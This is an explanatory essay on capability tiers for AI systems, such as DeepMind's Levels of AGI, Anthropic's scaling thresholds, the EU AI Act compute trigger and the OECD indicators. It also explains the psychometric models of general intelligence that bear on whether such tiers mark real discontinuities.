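# Capability tiers for AI and the psychometrics of intelligence

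## Background: capability tiers and the measurement of intelligence

A capability tier, or level, is one of a small ordered set of categories used to classify AI systems by what they can do. Researchers use tiers to describe how far AI has come, and companies and legislators use them to decide when a developer must take some precaution. Tiers divide ability into steps, although ability may well vary smoothly.

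Psychometrics, the branch of psychology that measures mental attributes, has worked on the same problem in people for more than a century. Psychometricians have argued over how abilities relate to one another, whether people differ in kind or only in degree, and where to set a pass mark. Some AI researchers now borrow from the field directly. For example, *A Definition of AGI* (2025) bases its score for AI systems on a standard model of human cognitive abilities.

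### Ladders and thresholds

Some frameworks are only descriptive, meaning that nobody has to do anything when a system reaches a given level. The most common example is Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI, which Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) proposed in *Position: Levels of AGI* as a way to chart progress toward artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI at least as capable as a human at most tasks). A general system is "Competent" if it does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most cognitive tasks, and higher levels are set at the 90th and 99th percentiles.

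An action threshold, or capability threshold, is a stated level of ability at which a developer's policy or a law requires someone to act. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote several into its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as if-then commitments. For example, if a model becomes able to help someone make a biological weapon, the company must bring in stricter safeguards against misuse and theft of the model. The company called each package of safeguards an AI Safety Level. According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, the original policy committed Anthropic to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level.

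European law uses a figure that is much easier to check. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act (AI Act Service Desk text), a general-purpose model is classed as a model "with systemic risk" if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that it has them once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). The capabilities are the threshold, and the operation count is the trigger, meaning the measured event that sets off the required action. The count is attractive because a developer can make it before anyone has tested the model. But computation is only a stand-in for ability, and the same article has the European Commission amend the figure when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary.

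People want capability tiers partly for a common language. Morris and colleagues point to the standard levels of driving automation, which allowed engineers and policymakers to talk clearly about self-driving cars, and they hope for the same with AGI. Tiers also make systems easier to compare, since a reader can take in "Level 2" much faster than forty benchmark scores. For safety, the most important reason is advance commitment. Anthropic wrote its policy for risks that did not yet exist, and wanted a rule that would make safeguards a condition of launching a model, even when there was pressure to launch quickly. It also hoped that other companies and governments could agree to act when a threshold was crossed.

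These commitments have proved hard to apply. In May 2025 Anthropic applied its stricter safety level to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed it. By 2026 it had found its preset capability levels "far more ambiguous than we anticipated", because some models had clearly come near a threshold and no test could settle whether they had passed it. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the company told investors it had met its threshold for AI speeding up AI research, based on the models it expected to build. According to the technical document for its newest released model, dated one day earlier, that model had not reached the threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. That seems right, and it means that deciding whether a threshold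 has been crossed takes more than reading a test score.

Part of the problem is that the tests are immature. The rest may come from the idea of a level of ability. To examine that idea, we can start with what psychologists found when they first measured several abilities at once.

### Spearman's schoolchildren

In *General Intelligence* (1904), the English psychologist Charles Spearman compared children's standing in school subjects with their performance on simple sensory tests. At one preparatory school, he had each boy's rank in classics, French, English, mathematics and music, and a measure of how finely the boy could tell two musical tones apart. He calculated the correlation between every pair of these measures. A correlation is a number between −1 and 1. At 1, the two sets of scores rise and fall together perfectly; at 0, they have no straight-line relation; below 0, a high score on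 one tends to go with a low score on the other.

All fifteen correlations were positive, ranging from 0.40, between music and pitch discrimination, to 0.83, between classics and French. Some could easily have been negative, since studying Latin takes time away from practicing the piano. Contrary to common-sense views of talent, musical ability correlated more strongly with classics (0.63) than with pitch discrimination.

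Scores on different ability tests all correlate positively, a pattern psychologists call the positive manifold. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, describes it as robust across sets of tests, populations and cultures.

Spearman's explanation has been more contentious. He proposed that every test draws on one common function, plus something specific to that test. To show that a hidden common element could be recovered from scores containing errors, he had a man and a woman each shoot several times at the same sequence of numbered bands. The man's hits correlated with the woman's at only 0.52 because both often missed. Inaccurate shooting also limited the correlation between each person's own rounds, which was 0.74 for the man and 0.36 for the woman. Dividing 0.52 by the square root of 0.74 × 0.36 corrects for this inaccuracy and gives almost exactly 1, so one could infer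 from the hits alone that the two had aimed at the same bands.

Spearman applied the same correction to the schoolchildren. The element common to the ratings of intelligence correlated at about 1 with the element common to the sensory tests, so he concluded that they were the same thing. He had little data for so broad a conclusion. His chief correlation in the preparatory school came from 22 pupils, and one corrected figure for a village school was 1.01, which is impossible for a correlation and suggests that the inputs were rough. His results also included an exception, in which two Latin exercises shared something with each other that they did not share with two French ones. The common function therefore could not account for everything that closely related subjects shared. Later psychologists considered such exceptions important.

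### From a table of correlations to one number

Invented figures make the method easier to follow. Suppose several hundred people take four tests, and their scores correlate like this:

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Digit memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
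| Digit memory | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1.00 |

The table shows a positive manifold. How much of it can a single score per person capture?

In principal component analysis, the analyst first rescales each of the four tests so that its variance (the average squared distance from the mean) is 1, which makes the total variance 4. The analyst then finds the weighted sum of the four scores that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, because otherwise anyone could increase the variance just by choosing bigger weights.

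Equal weights of one half are a fair first guess. The variance of that sum is the total of all sixteen entries in the table, 9.02, divided by four, or about 2.26. It would have been 1 if the four tests had been uncorrelated. The best possible weights are slightly higher for vocabulary and slightly lower for digit memory, and they raise the variance only to 2.27. This best sum is the first principal component. It accounts for 2.27 of the four units of variance, so it "explains" 57% of the total. The next component, which must be uncorrelated with the first, explains 18%.

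"Explains" has a technical meaning here that misleads people. Suppose we use only each person's score on the first component to predict their four test results as well as possible. The squared errors, added up over all people and tests, will be 57% lower than if we had always guessed each test's average. This does not mean that 57% of anybody's ability is general, and the figure would change with a different set of tests or a different group of people. Krakauer gives 40 to 60% as the typical share for human test batteries, so the invented table is fairly ordinary.

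Factor analysis, the method that grew out of Spearman's work, models each test score as a multiple of a common factor plus a remainder that belongs to that test alone, part special skill and part error. The multiplier is the test's loading. If the model holds, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. All six correlations in the table above fit the model perfectly, with loadings of 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.6 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for digit memory. For example, the correlation between vocabulary and arithmetic is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. Real tables never fit this neatly, and analysts usually have to add more factors.

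Squaring a loading gives the share of that test's variance due to the factor. The average over the four tests is about 44%, compared with 57% for the principal component. Both figures are correct, but the component includes some of the variance unique to each test, which factor analysis excludes. A claim that a general factor explains a certain percentage of performance, in people or in AI systems, is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which method produced it.

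The common factor is a latent variable, a quantity that analysts infer from several scores instead of observing directly. When it summarises what all the tests in a broad battery share, psychologists call it the general factor, or *g*.

### A summary or a cause

*Network Models for Cognitive Development and Intelligence* (van der Maas, Kan and colleagues, 2017) describes two ways to interpret a factor such as *g*, which differ on whether it exists in the way that temperature does. The choice of interpretation affects almost everything that one can conclude from a test score.

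A factor found in a set of correlated scores can be interpreted in two ways. On the reflective interpretation, the factor is a common cause of the scores. For example, if several mediocre thermometers are each read in many different places, their readings will correlate, and a factor analysis will yield one strong factor. That factor is temperature, a real property of the air that makes every reading rise or fall. On the formative interpretation, the factor is only a summary of the scores, much as an economic index reduces a complicated situation to one figure. The index may be very useful, but it doesn't cause companies to prosper. The arithmetic can be identical in both cases, so an analyst can't tell from the correlations alone which interpretation applies.

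Spearman's target was like the thermometer case because both people aimed at a real sequence of bands, which he could inspect directly. Nobody can inspect intelligence this way, so Krakauer separates psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity that hardly anyone disputes, from psychological *g*, a supposed single capacity that would explain the regularity. van der Maas and colleagues add that a century of research has produced no agreement on where *g* comes from, and that one factor in the scores does not imply one general-intelligence module in the brain. The same correlations could arise if abilities helped one another grow, as vocabulary and reasoning do.

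Defenders of *g* can point out that, whatever it is, it predicts success at school and at work. But an index can also predict things, so this doesn't settle which interpretation is right. The two interpretations imply different effects when someone intervenes. Warming a room makes every thermometer in it rise, whereas raising one ingredient of an economic index raises the index but may leave the other ingredients unchanged.

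This matters in practice for AI because developers constantly change their systems. If a single underlying capacity drives a model's scores, a large gain in mathematics that came from that capacity suggests that untested abilities, possibly including dangerous ones, may have improved too. If the overall score is only an index, the gain is much weaker evidence of this, and evaluators would need to test each dangerous ability separately.

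### What a line marks

Even if *g* is real and causal, ability could still be either continuous or divided into steps. Factor analysis normally assumes that the latent variable is continuous, so it cannot show that ability is continuous. A positive manifold does not settle the question either. If half of a population were good at all four tests and the other half were bad at all four, with no correlation between the tests within either half, every pair of tests would still correlate positively across the whole population, even though it contains two distinct groups.

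The central question about any tiered framework is therefore whether ability changes at its tier boundaries or only the label does, and answering it requires separate evidence.

Temperature again gives a clear example of each. Water freezes at 0°C, so a line drawn there marks a real change in how water behaves. A thermostat set to 20°C works well even though no such change happens in a room at that temperature.

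The percentile thresholds in *Levels of AGI* look like chosen points on a continuous scale. If three systems perform at the 49th, 51st and 89th percentiles of skilled adults, the first two are placed in different levels despite being nearly the same, while the second and third share a level. This description is probably compatible with the intent of the framework. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from Google DeepMind that shares several authors with the original, describes the levels as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional. It proposes plotting a system's standing against a human sample on ten separate faculties, without combining the results into a single rank.

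A threshold can be useful even when nothing changes abruptly at that point. People do not mature overnight on their eighteenth birthday, and a driver just under the alcohol limit is about as impaired as one just over it. Both thresholds work because people can check them, know them in advance, and set them roughly where the harm from acting too late begins to outweigh the harm from acting too soon. But such a threshold does not show that cases on either side differ in kind, so a model cannot be assumed safe just because it falls slightly below a capability threshold. Where no natural break exists, setting a threshold means deciding which mistakes to tolerate, so whoever sets it should justify choosing that point over nearby ones.

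Anyone judging or designing a tiered framework can first ask what its levels are meant to show, since purely descriptive levels need less support than a threshold that triggers duties. The next questions are what model of human ability the framework relies on and whether AI systems show the same structure of abilities as people, because tests and percentiles made for humans may not mean the same thing when a machine takes them. After that come the questions of how a real stage would differ statistically from a cut on a continuous scale, and whether the record of AI performance contains any jumps. The design work comes last and includes combining uneven scores into one level, setting the threshold with some allowance for measurement error, and deciding which safety measures and legal duties the threshold is reliable enough to support.

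## Establishing what a framework's levels claim

The statement "this model is at Level 2" means little until the reader knows five things about the ladder:

- the quantity that the levels measure, which could be the quality of a system's work, its independence from human supervision, or the share of paid work it could take over;
- the range of tasks that count;
- the human reference group, if the levels compare AI systems with people;
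- the combining rule, which turns results on many separate tasks into one level;
- what the boundary between two levels is supposed to mean.

Most frameworks leave at least one of these unstated. Readers then fill in their own version, often without noticing, and argue about a system's level when they disagree about what the framework's levels mean.

The boundary between two levels is especially easy to misread, because it suggests a discontinuity, which can mean at least four things. Scores can jump over time, as when they creep up for years and then double in a month. The systems that exist at one moment can fall into clusters with almost nothing in between. The relationships between abilities can change. For example, skill at chess might not predict skill at translation among older programs, but might predict it among newer ones. Finally, consequences can jump while ability rises smoothly,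 just as a river behind a levee can rise a centimetre an hour and flood the town only when it reaches the top.

Any of these can happen without the others. If a developer releases a model far better than anything before it, and rivals then release weaker, cheaper models that fill the range between it and older ones, there has been a jump over time but there is no lasting gap between groups. The flood can happen without a jump in the water level. Each sense therefore needs its own evidence. Claims about groups should be tested against the distribution of scores across many systems, while claims about consequences need evidence about the economy or about harm, which benchmark scores alone can't supply.

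### Levels of AGI, item by item

Morris and colleagues classify systems on two dimensions. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with people, and generality is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard. Their full grid, with some of their examples, looks like this:

| Level | Performance | Narrow systems | General systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No AI | – | Calculator software | Amazon Mechanical Turk (human workers) |
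| 1: Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled human | Simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2, Gemini |
| 2: Competent | At least 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri, Watson | Not yet achieved |
| 3: Expert | At least 90th percentile | Grammarly, DALL-E 2 | Not yet achieved |
| 4: Exceptional | At least 99th percentile | Deep Blue, AlphaGo | Not yet achieved |
| 5: Superhuman | Better than all humans | AlphaFold, Stockfish | Not yet achieved |

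The right-hand column is old. The authors revised the paper in September 2025 and renamed Level 4, which had been "Virtuoso", but their discussion of language models is still dated "as of this writing in September 2023". People still cite the column as current. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, repeats in an overview of AGI definitions that "current AI systems like ChatGPT and Gemini" count as Emerging. The classification covers the first generation of chatbots, not the models of late 2026.

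Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) give a more recent judgement in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report that shares two authors, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, with the original paper. They use "AGI" to mean Level 2, Competent AGI, and write that current models are already superhuman in many respects "but not yet general enough". The report mentions AI's solution of the forced Navier–Stokes problem, so the judgement takes this autumn's systems into account. However, they make it only in passing and give no test results to support it.

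Morris and colleagues want to grade what a system can do, regardless of how it does it or whether anyone has deployed it. They estimate that the image generator DALL-E 2 performs at the Expert level, since it draws better than most people, but add that it may only be Competent in practice because most users can't write prompts that get the best out of it. So a level describes a system's potential, which may be higher than its everyday performance.

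The range of tasks is "most cognitive tasks", meaning non-physical ones, including metacognitive tasks such as learning a new skill or knowing when to ask for help. The authors leave open which tasks belong in the set and whether a system must always pass some of them, and they expect testers to keep adding new tasks to any benchmark.

The human reference group depends on the level and the task. At Levels 2 to 4, the percentiles refer to adults who have the relevant skill, so a system's English writing is compared only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the standard much more demanding for rare skills such as organic chemistry, where the median skilled adult has years of training. Level 1 compares systems with unskilled humans, and Level 5 compares them with everybody.

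Changing the group can move a level a long way without anyone renaming it. In the 2023 grid, artificial superintelligence only has to beat every individual human. Genewein and colleagues ask it to beat tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. They fix the date because people with better tools can do more, which makes human performance a moving target. (Taken to the extreme, people could match a superintelligence at anything by first building one.)

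The combining rule is the weakest part of the framework, because the paper supports at least three versions of it. A Competent AGI must reach the median on "most" tasks, which suggests anything over half. Later the paper gives no exact percentage but suggests it will be "very high", though probably below 100%. It also states that to show a system is *not* at a level, one need only identify tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. Suppose a model reaches the skilled median on 70 of a benchmark's 100 tasks. It is a Competent AGI under the first rule but not under the second. It also fails under the third if the other 30 include tasks most people can do, such as planning a week's work. Two careful readers could therefore classify the same model differently without either misreading the paper.

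*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes a ladder with an explicit rule for reaching each level. It groups tests into families such as reasoning, memory and tool use, and a system's score in each family is its worst result on any test battery in that family. To reach a level, the system must clear a separate threshold in every family. The rule is clear but harsh, since a bad result on one battery can keep a system from reaching a level even if it does well on all the others.

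### What happens at the boundary

Morris and colleagues write that Competent AGI "may precipitate rapid societal change once achieved". They say that Expert AGI is likely to displace jobs as more industries find that machines can substitute for people, and that many of the most extreme risks are most likely to emerge at Level 4 and above. They also say that progress between levels may be nonlinear, and that a system able to learn new skills might advance faster. This mildly suggests a jump over time, but they don't suggest a gap between groups of systems or a change in how abilities are related. Their colleagues at DeepMind describe the framework as treating intelligence as continuous and multidimensional, so the discontinuity in it is chiefly one of consequences.

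The levels measure a system's potential, but society changes only when people use the system. If a Competent AGI cost ten thousand dollars an hour to run, or if its developer kept it in a laboratory, it would have reached that level and most people's lives would be the same. A system that was brilliant at software and poor at most other things could also transform an industry while still being classed as Narrow. "Levels of AGI" warns, for example, that strong chemical engineering without strong ethical reasoning could be a dangerous combination, but a single level can't show that a system has this profile.

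Genewein and colleagues are also less confident that one boundary will matter so much. They think a series of transformative changes across science and technology may be a more accurate picture than a single step change caused by the arrival of human-level AGI. They take inspiration from the Legg-Hutter score, a theoretical measure of intelligence that averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks, giving simpler tasks more weight. On that measure intelligence is a continuum, so they see no need to say exactly where AGI begins. That is reasonable for a paper about long-run trends, but a company that had promised to act when its model became an AGI would need a defined boundary.

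The analogy with driving automation hides a related problem. The standard levels for cars, published by the engineering body SAE International, mainly describe how driving is divided between the person and the machine. At the lower levels, the driver has to watch the road the whole time. At higher levels, the car takes over completely in some conditions, and at the top level it does so everywhere. Crossing one of those boundaries changes what the person in the driver's seat has to do, even if the car's steering has improved only slightly. A writing system's user has no comparable change in role when the system goes from slightly below the median skilled writer to slightly above.

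The same paper has a second ladder, which has received less attention but matches the driving levels more closely. It runs from "No AI", through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to a fully autonomous agent. Morris and colleagues say that greater ability "unlocks" these levels of autonomy without determining them, because people can still choose to give a capable system little autonomy. They also note that a car able to drive itself anywhere would still be a narrow AI. So someone who likes the driving analogy because it makes responsibilities clear should probably borrow from the autonomy ladder rather than the percentiles.

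### Two boxes for generality

The grid has six levels of performance but only two of generality. Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have objected that generality isn't binary, which seems right. A system that could do all of mathematics, programming and physics but couldn't negotiate or plan a holiday would fit badly in either column. The writer Benjamin Todd makes a similar point in *Do we already have AGI?*, saying that both dimensions are continuous and that the point at which a system becomes general enough is ultimately arbitrary.

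The paper's definition treats generality as a range of tasks, which can be wider or narrower. Only the table requires systems to be classed as either narrow or general. It lists the same language models twice, as Emerging general systems and as Competent narrow systems for short essays and simple coding. A more informative report would give the share of tasks at each standard. For example, a model might reach the skilled median on 80% of tasks and the 90th percentile on 40%, and beat everyone on 10%. This takes one more line than "Level 2" but doesn't depend on where anyone draws the boundary of "general".

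### OpenAI's stages and the OECD's scales

The blog post *AGI: Are We There Yet?* (2025) summarises the five stages of OpenAI's ladder as chatbots, reasoners (human-level problem solving), agents (which can take actions), innovators (which aid in invention) and organisations (which can run companies). The stages differ in the kind of work involved more than in the amount of one ability. Only the second stage mentions a human standard, and it doesn't specify which humans. These short descriptions also include no list of tasks and no rule for combining task results.

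The levels do imply an order, but events have cast some doubt on it. In November 2025 the blog's author judged that reasoners were emerging, that agents were at an early stage and that innovators had not arrived. AI systems have since found major mathematical proofs, which surely counts as aiding invention. Yet it would be rash to conclude that every earlier stage is complete, or that a model that can prove a theorem can also be trusted to run a month-long project. Ranking different kinds of work as levels makes sense only if each kind requires the ones below it, and someone would have to show that it does.

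In 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) published a trial version of a much more detailed framework. Its AI Capability Indicators are nine separate scales, each with five levels. Three scales concern the physical world (vision, the handling of objects, and robotic intelligence). The other six cover language; creativity; problem solving; social interaction; metacognition and critical thinking; and knowledge, learning and memory. The method chapter, *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities*, defines Level 1 as problems that AI has already solved, such as retrieving information with Google Search, and Level 5 as simulating every aspect of the human ability. To earn a rating, AI must perform robustly and reliably up to that level. Experts make a judgement where good tests don't exist.

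The ratings describe the state of the art across the whole field, so the language rating may come from a chatbot and the manipulation rating from a robot arm. The OECD suggests that Level 5 on all nine scales could serve as a benchmark for human-level general intelligence, but nine specialised systems could meet that benchmark without any of them being general. The benchmark also needs to require that a single system reach Level 5 on every scale. The human reference group is also inconsistent, since some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts. The OECD lists this among the things to fix.

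The OECD makes a stronger claim about boundaries than Morris and colleagues do. It describes its levels as "marked by clear qualitative differences, not just gradual improvements in performance". The tasks may well differ in this way, since retrieving a document and arguing about its meaning are different activities. But the systems that attempt them can still improve by small steps. The written descriptions can't show that AI systems jump from one level to the next or cluster at the levels.

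The beta report placed AI between Levels 2 and 3 across the scales, but those ratings date from November 2024 and are now out of date. The OECD planned a first update for the beginning of 2026, and in 2026 it released *The OECD AI exposure measure*, which compares the nine AI ratings with what different occupations require. It finds current AI closest to routine information processing and administrative work, and furthest from jobs that need contextual judgement and responsibility. The comparison is only as current as its ratings, so it is worth checking their date before using it.

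### Marking the definitions

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tries to assess AGI definitions systematically. The study asks whether a definition could settle, for independent judges, whether a particular system is an AGI. It marks five types of definition as low, partial or high on each of five criteria:

| Type of definition | Testable | Requires breadth | Explicit about autonomy | Clear standard of comparison | Stable over time |
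|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beats humans at cognitive tasks | Partial | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Replaces human labour | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Levels of AGI | Partial | High | High | Partial | Partial |
| Matches a human ability profile | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |
| Learns new skills efficiently | High | High | Partial | High | Partial |

The study doesn't add up the marks because a total would hide the disagreements they are meant to expose. It also records who wrote each definition, who benefits from a verdict, who certifies it, whether outsiders can check or appeal it, and who may change the rules. For Levels of AGI, the choice of benchmarks and any future revision remain linked to the laboratory that wrote it. Aguilera Briones treats this as a fact about governance, not as evidence of bias.

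One person chose the definitions, wrote the criteria and gave the marks, and the study acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether other markers would agree. I expect some disagreement about the "high" for breadth given to Levels of AGI, because "partial" would be just as defensible. A framework can earn a "high" by fixing the set of domains in advance, which Morris and colleagues chose not to do, or by requiring success in conditions for which the system was not prepared. Their insistence on learning new skills partly meets the second requirement.

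In its most useful part, the study takes the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks, and checks it against each type of definition using evidence from 2024 and 2025. Only the first type can support the claim, and only if one accepts the chosen tasks as broad enough. Under Levels of AGI, the systems rank as Emerging. The ability-profile approach also uses a well-educated adult as its standard, but it requires a match across the whole profile, and the systems had serious weaknesses in long-term memory. The labour definition could not be applied without evidence about jobs. Comparing systems with a well-educated adult can therefore lead to opposite verdicts, depending on how the definition combines results.

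### Has AGI arrived?

The same thing happened in public in 2026. The consultancy Forrester said that AGI had arrived in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*. Part of its evidence came from ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that people find manageable. Leading models had scored about 1% on it before OpenAI's Astra scored 62.7%. But Genewein and colleagues think that current models are not yet general enough.

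Forrester could be correct that a model is "competent AGI" and DeepMind correct that the same model is not, because they use the term differently. Forrester means a system that works effectively within a specific domain, under close supervision, and carries out related tasks over several days. In the DeepMind grid, ability within one domain would normally belong in the Narrow column.

Earlier in the year, when people on social media were calling Claude Code and GPT-5.3 AGI, Todd argued that they weren't. Part of that disagreement was about the reference group. Those systems could already do things that most people can't, such as win gold at the mathematics olympiad, but Todd thinks beating randomly selected people isn't very interesting, since employers hire specialists. Todd also cited the 2025 revision of Levels of AGI as still rating AI as Emerging, but that rating dates from 2023, and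 Todd relies on it too heavily.

Todd's main evidence was a list of things that AI then did worse than almost all humans, including managing projects longer than a couple of days, navigating visually, dealing with people who are trying to cheat it, and learning from experience over more than about a week. Some of these weaknesses may have shrunk since. A more lasting problem is the combining rule: Todd describes AGI as being more capable than skilled humans at *most* cognitive tasks, and a list of failures can't refute "most" unless we know how many tasks there are and how much each one counts. It would refute "nearly all", the standard in Geoffrey Hinton's definition, which Todd also quotes. I suspect many people who argue about whether AGI has arrived largely agree about what the models can do, but disagree about whether AGI has to be better at "most" tasks or "nearly all" of them.

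They also differ about what the boundary means. Todd worries that announcing AGI now would lead people to ask why things aren't crazier if AGI is such a big deal. This treats AGI as a point at which there is a jump in consequences such as economic growth, which would become explosive. For someone who grades potential, as Morris and colleagues do, the lack of upheaval is much weaker evidence against AGI, because businesses may not yet be making full use of the systems. OpenAI's charter sets another boundary at "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Morris and colleagues match that to Exceptional AGI, two levels above the one they consider closest to most definitions.

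Todd advises talking about something more precise where possible. One example is the "Automated Coder", a milestone that the forecasting group AI Futures defines as an AI that can do all the coding work of a project to build AGI, replacing the project's entire software engineering staff. This definition specifies the tasks, the people for comparison and the combining rule. The group chose the milestone because it lies on the way to AI that improves itself. People could still disagree about whether a company had reached it, but they would be disagreeing about the company rather than about what the milestone means. Such a milestone covers very little, though. A safety team couldn't use it to judge an AI's abilities in biology or persuasion, so a framework built this way needs a separate milestone for each danger, unless there is good reason to think that the abilities rise together.

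## Choosing a model of how human abilities are related

Testing every dangerous ability separately is expensive, and a safety team could run fewer tests if abilities reliably rose together. Psychologists have several explanations for the positive manifold in people, and they differ on whether improving one ability improves the rest.

### A hierarchy with g at the top

Spearman's single factor soon proved too simple. Kan, van der Maas and Levine report in *Extending psychometric network analysis* that when researchers analysed broader sets of tests, some tests still correlated after the researchers had removed the effect of the common factor, much as Spearman's two Latin exercises had. Using several independent factors didn't work either, because broad abilities such as verbal skill and memory correlate with each other. Psychologists therefore let the factors correlate and added another factor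 above them to explain the correlations.

Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory is the standard hierarchy of this kind, with narrow abilities at the bottom, broad abilities above them and *g* at the top. *Psychometric Network Analysis of the Hungarian WAIS* (Schmank, Goring and colleagues, 2019) fits a version with five broad abilities to the fifteen subtests of the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, the test battery used in much of this debate. The five abilities are crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge, such as vocabulary), fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), visuospatial ability, working memory and processing speed.

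A higher-order model needs only two equations. With every quantity scaled to have a variance of 1, they are:

test score = λ × broad ability + remainder

broad ability = γ × *g* + remainder

Here λ is the test's loading on its broad ability and γ is the broad ability's loading on *g*. Under this model, the correlation between two tests is the product of the loadings along the path that joins them. Suppose a vocabulary test loads 0.8 on verbal ability, which loads 0.8 on *g*, and a symbol-matching test loads 0.8 on processing speed, which loads 0.6 on *g*. The two tests should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.8, or about 0.31. Two tests that each load 0.8 on verbal ability are joined by a shorter path and should correlate at 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. The model thus accounts for both the positive manifold and the higher correlations within each family of tests.

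If the model is read as a claim about causes, *g* affects all the abilities below it, but those abilities don't affect one another. A rise in *g* would therefore improve them all, while a rise in verbal ability for some other reason would improve verbal test scores and leave processing speed unchanged. Candidates for what *g* might be include working memory capacity, brain plasticity and the efficiency of the mitochondria that supply cells with energy, but none is generally accepted.

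A framework can also use CHC theory simply as a list of abilities to test, without accepting that a single capacity sits at the top of the hierarchy.

### Bifactor models

In the hierarchy, the ratio between the effect of *g* and the effect of the part of verbal ability that is independent of *g* must be the same for every verbal test. In the example, *g* affects vocabulary only through verbal ability, so its total effect is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. The independent part of verbal ability has an effect of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48. For another verbal test with a loading of 0.5, the effects are 0.40 and 0.30. The ratio is four to three for both tests.

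A bifactor model removes this restriction. Each test loads directly on a general factor and on one group factor, such as a verbal factor, and all the factors are uncorrelated. The analyst estimates every loading freely, so one verbal test can load mostly on the general factor and another mostly on the verbal factor.

The bifactor model's extra freedom nearly always improves the fit. The hierarchy is a special case of the bifactor model, so the bifactor model can always match its raw fit and usually beats it. This makes it less impressive that the bifactor model wins more than 90% of direct comparisons with the hierarchy, a finding cited in *Why Do Bi-Factor Models Outperform Higher-Order g Factor Models?* (Kan, Psychogyiopoulos and colleagues, 2024).

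The factors are also harder to interpret. The verbal factor in a bifactor model is whatever the verbal tests still share after the general factor is removed, which is not what most people mean by verbal ability. Kan, de Jonge and colleagues (2020), in *How to Compare Psychometric Factor and Network Models*, think that such a model can summarise the correlations well without representing what produced them. Someone designing a ladder can use a bifactor model to find out how much of a score is general, but it is a poor guide to what will happen if a developer improves one ability.

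### Overlapping processes

Tests might correlate simply because each one measures several things. In the sampling theory of Godfrey Thomson and Edward Thorndike, each test draws on many small, independent mental processes, and two tests correlate to the extent that they draw on the same ones. If every process counts equally, the correlation is the number of shared processes divided by the square root of the product of the number of processes in each test. Two tests that use twenty processes each and share ten will correlate at 10 ÷ √(20 × 20), or 0.5. All the tests in a battery can correlate positively (a positive manifold) even if no single process is used in every test.

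The psychologists Arthur Jensen and Hans Eysenck raised three objections to sampling theory. First, some very narrow tests load highly on *g*, although the theory seems to predict high loadings only for complex tests that use many processes. Second, repeating digits forwards and backwards correlate only modestly, while some tests that look unrelated correlate strongly. Third, brain damage sometimes impairs one specific ability, although the theory seems to predict a general decline. Van der Maas and colleagues replied in 2017 that these empirical claims may not be robust. They also think it is probably impossible to make a test that measures only one thing, so some overlap between tests seems inevitable.

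Process overlap theory, which Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway proposed in 2016, is a more structured version. It separates general processes, mostly executive ones such as controlling attention, from processes specific to verbal, spatial or other material. A verbal test and a spatial test use different specific processes but share many executive ones, so their scores correlate. Schmank and colleagues explain that in this theory there is no general ability, and *g* results from the correlations rather than causing them.

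Under this theory, someone with poor control of attention could do badly on many kinds of test despite having an excellent vocabulary. If a person fails a task whenever one of the processes it needs fails, strength in the others can't make up for it.

### Abilities that help one another grow

In the mutualism model, abilities correlate because each helps the others develop. Van der Maas, Dolan and colleagues took the idea from ecology in *A Dynamical Model of General Intelligence* (2006). If some lakes have clearer water, more fish and more plant species than others, a biologist can explain this by how the parts of an ecosystem affect one another, without looking for a general factor of lake quality. Abilities may also affect one another. A better short-term memory helps a child find better strategies, and better strategies use memory more efficiently.

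The model describes the growth of each ability with one equation:

dxᵢ/dt = aᵢxᵢ(1 − xᵢ/Kᵢ) + aᵢ Σⱼ Mᵢⱼxⱼxᵢ/Kᵢ

- xᵢ is the person's level of ability i, and dxᵢ/dt is how fast it is growing.
- aᵢ is a growth rate, which sets how quickly the ability develops.
- Kᵢ is the ability's capacity, the level it would reach with no help from the others.
- Mᵢⱼ is how strongly ability j helps ability i.
- Σⱼ means that one adds up the help from every ability other than i.

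The first half of the equation gives an S-shaped curve, in which the ability grows quickly and then levels off near its capacity. The second half adds the boost from the other abilities, which raises the ability above that level. Growth rates, capacities and starting points vary from person to person, while the strengths in M are the same for everyone.

van der Maas and colleagues simulated 1,000 people with sixteen abilities each. They drew the sixteen capacities independently, so a person with a high capacity for one ability was no more likely than anyone else to have a high capacity for another. They set every Mᵢⱼ to 0.05. By the time the abilities had stopped growing, they correlated at about 0.5, and a model with one general factor fitted them well, although the simulation contained nothing general.

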